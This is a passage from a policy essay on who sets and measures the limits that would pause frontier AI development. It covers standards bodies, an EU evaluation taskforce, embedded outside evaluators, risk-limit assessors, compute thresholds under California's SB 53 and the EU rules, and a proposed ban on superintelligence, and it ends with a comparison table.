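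For AI, the Commission's power to write its own specification is also only a fallback. It must first ask the standards bodies for a harmonised standard. It can use the power if they refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, provided no suitable one is likely to appear within a reasonable time. The Commission has not asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard on dangerous-capability evaluations, so it could not yet write its own. If the EU later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the corresponding part of its specification.

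Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to preside over contested standards, normally through common specifications. According to the University of Birmingham, their proposal would give the public more say in the drafting. They saw JTC 21's missed deadline as an opportunity to start making these changes.

The case for a cut-off is convincing, because expertise in virology or software engineering cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. But the proposal leaves open who would decide which standards are contested, and by what criteria. Developers would have a strong incentive to argue that a dangerous-capability evaluation is an ordinary safety test that belongs with the standards bodies.

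The Commission would also need people who know how to test models, and the taskforce proposed by Paskov and colleagues is meant to provide that expertise. The taskforce would publish updated evaluation standards about once a year, or sooner in urgent cases. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit tests by developers, the EU's AI Office and other assessors, before and after a model's release.

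This taskforce's independence would depend partly on where the EU put it. Paskov and colleagues suggest either the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, or its advisory forum, which could include industry experts. The panel would be the better place to set cut-offs, because it could still hear from developers without having them as members.

The taskforce would still depend on developers for information. Its designers want companies to supply their test results, details of the methods and staff time they put into elicitation, and versions of their models without safeguards. They also want the taskforce to be able to train a model further, as a determined attacker might. They hoped that companies would promise this access in the EU's code of practice, but the final code did not create the taskforce. They acknowledge that it could also fail because it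 might be unable to match industry salaries, or because its standards might give people false confidence that the risks were under control.

### Outside measurement

Embedded evaluators have employee-like access, so they can look at how the company tested a model and ask what it left out. This takes away some of the developer's control over elicitation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive such access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biological-risk specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, so an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have had a partnership to sell AI services to businesses since December 2025. A strict rule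 on conflicts of interest might exclude Accenture because of that partnership.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes outside evaluators who would do more than test models. They would also verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators who tracked these figures could notice a sudden acceleration in AI development before anyone had trained or tested the resulting model.

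Access matters because an independent tester who can see very little may miss as much as an employee who would rather not look. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to allow for both problems. Each hour of testing would count in proportion to the tester's independence and access, so

credited hours = hours × independence × access

Full access to a model's internals would count as 1, and only being able to send it questions and read the answers would count as 0.2. A thousand hours by a fully independent team with that limited access would be worth 200, the same as a thousand hours by the company's own team with full access but an independence score of, say, 0.2. An embedded evaluator could score well on both access and independence. Mehta calls the access figures placeholders, and notes that outside evaluators, including government institutes, often get less access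 than a company's own testers.

The arrangement still depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic chose its embedded evaluators and used its right to redact METR's November assessment. A company could also decline to work again with an evaluator it found too critical, and evaluators know this. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside audits but creates no legal duty. Mehta would put the export-control bureau and NIST's AI centre in charge of incident reports, but found that neither American agency has the power to demand them. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. That would be a substantial improvement if the law also let someone other than the company choose the evaluators and decide what they could publish.

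Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of this new access useful. Besides access, evaluators need a cut-off to compare their findings with. Without one, they cannot say that work on a model should stop, even if they measure it perfectly.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* about a week after the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The group's preferred long-term option is a legal limit on the existential risk that each company may create, meaning the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would appoint several outside risk assessors with employee-level access, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether a company was within the limit.

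The example limit is 1% a month for each company. With three companies over eighteen months, the total would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

That is close to the group's estimate of around 40% for its scheme, compared with 75% for development at full speed. These are rough guesses by people who are unusually worried about AI, but the calculation still shows a problem with a monthly limit. If development slowed and the same limit therefore applied for three years, the total would rise to 66%. A regulator would also need a limit on the total, or a monthly limit that fell as the schedule lengthened.

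Unlike a plain speed limit, a risk limit rewards a company for making its models safer, but it relies heavily on judgement. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.7% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.3%, and the company has to stop. If the most pessimistic assessor has a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average is 0.96%, and the company may continue. Developers would therefore lobby over who the assessors were and how much weight each one had, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which assessor is usually right.

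The AI Futures Project expects this pressure and says it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist it. The group warns that a badly run institution could crowd out measures that are harder to game. A hostile government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. The group would start with cruder rules, such as requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers, which leaves less for building new models.

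Auditors could check how a developer divides its computing power more easily than they could check a risk estimate, although the developer would still take the first measurement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, classify it by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen admit that the line between the two kinds of work is hard to define. They think the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

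### Limits fixed in law

A developer cannot change a number in a statute by publishing a new version of its own policy. The main example for AI is the compute threshold, which is 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and 10²⁵ in the EU.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said people often overestimate the computing power behind its models, many of which were far below that threshold. The figure covers all training, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

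Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", so its developer does not have to publish the risk information the law requires for frontier model releases. Anthropic probably remains covered, because "most" leaves room for models above the line, and a company with even one such model must have a safety framework. Anthropic also publishes system cards voluntarily. But another developer could build a model as capable as some of the best of 2026 without ever crossing the line, and would then have no obligations under SB 53.

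Laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably cover less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years and one month, and then fall below it.

The EU can adjust its threshold more easily than California can. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

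Many proposals for international pause agreements rely on inspectors watching the largest computing centres, on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model anywhere else. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that recent improvements have cut the requirement to about a third, and that a model as good as Anthropic's first Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ operations to train.

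Only Anthropic had the data to show that its models were below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nesov, who publishes some of the most detailed outside estimates, had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶. Under that estimate, California's rules for frontier models would have applied to all of them. He now thinks that several took fewer than 10²⁶. Anthropic has given only an upper limit for "most" models, without a figure for any single one. In its October update, it had listed compute among the facts it considered too commercially sensitive to publish.

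Under a compute threshold, the developer still does the measuring, although it only has to count the operations used in training. It may also have some say in which operations count. For example, a company can train a very large model and use its output to train a smaller one, and the smaller model's total will look low if it leaves out the larger model's training. Legislators could address much of this by defining the count in detail and requiring companies to report the operations used for every large model, including those below the threshold.

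A law can also list forbidden abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. Such a list would let Congress, rather than developers, choose which abilities matter, and it would not become outdated merely because training became more efficient. But someone would still have to decide how to test for each trait and what score proved that a model had it. If legislators define a trait too broadly, they may ban ordinary products. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that this bill would criminalise existing AI. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could do the testing if it had the necessary staff and access.

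### Which link each arrangement protects

The table matches these arrangements to the steps that lead from a feared harm to a pause: the threat scenario, the capability threshold, the evaluation, the elicitation, the cut-off, the burden of proof and the final decision.

| Arrangement | What it protects best | What developers could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced seats | The vote on the capability threshold and the cut-off | The first draft, the elicitation and the decision to halt |
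| Public veto | The capability threshold and the cut-off, against a draft that is clearly too weak | The first draft, and training while a new draft is on its way |
| Public authorship | The threat scenario, the capability threshold and the cut-off | The elicitation, unless officials can test the models |
| Outside measurement | The evaluation and the elicitation | Access, publication and, without a legal limit, the cut-off |
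| Compute threshold in law | The cut-off | The count of operations |
| Banned traits in law | The capability threshold | The evaluation, the elicitation and the score that proves a trait |

None of these arrangements by itself decides who bears the burden of proof. A balanced committee or a public author could write a strict cut-off without saying whether, when a result is uncertain, the developer must show safety or testers must show danger. The AI Futures Project would act on the assessors' average estimate, which favours neither side but ignores how unsure they are. Legislators could settle this with one sentence. In the worked example with full elicitation and a 50% cut-off, moving the burden from testers to the developer brought the halt forward from 8.7 months to 3.3.
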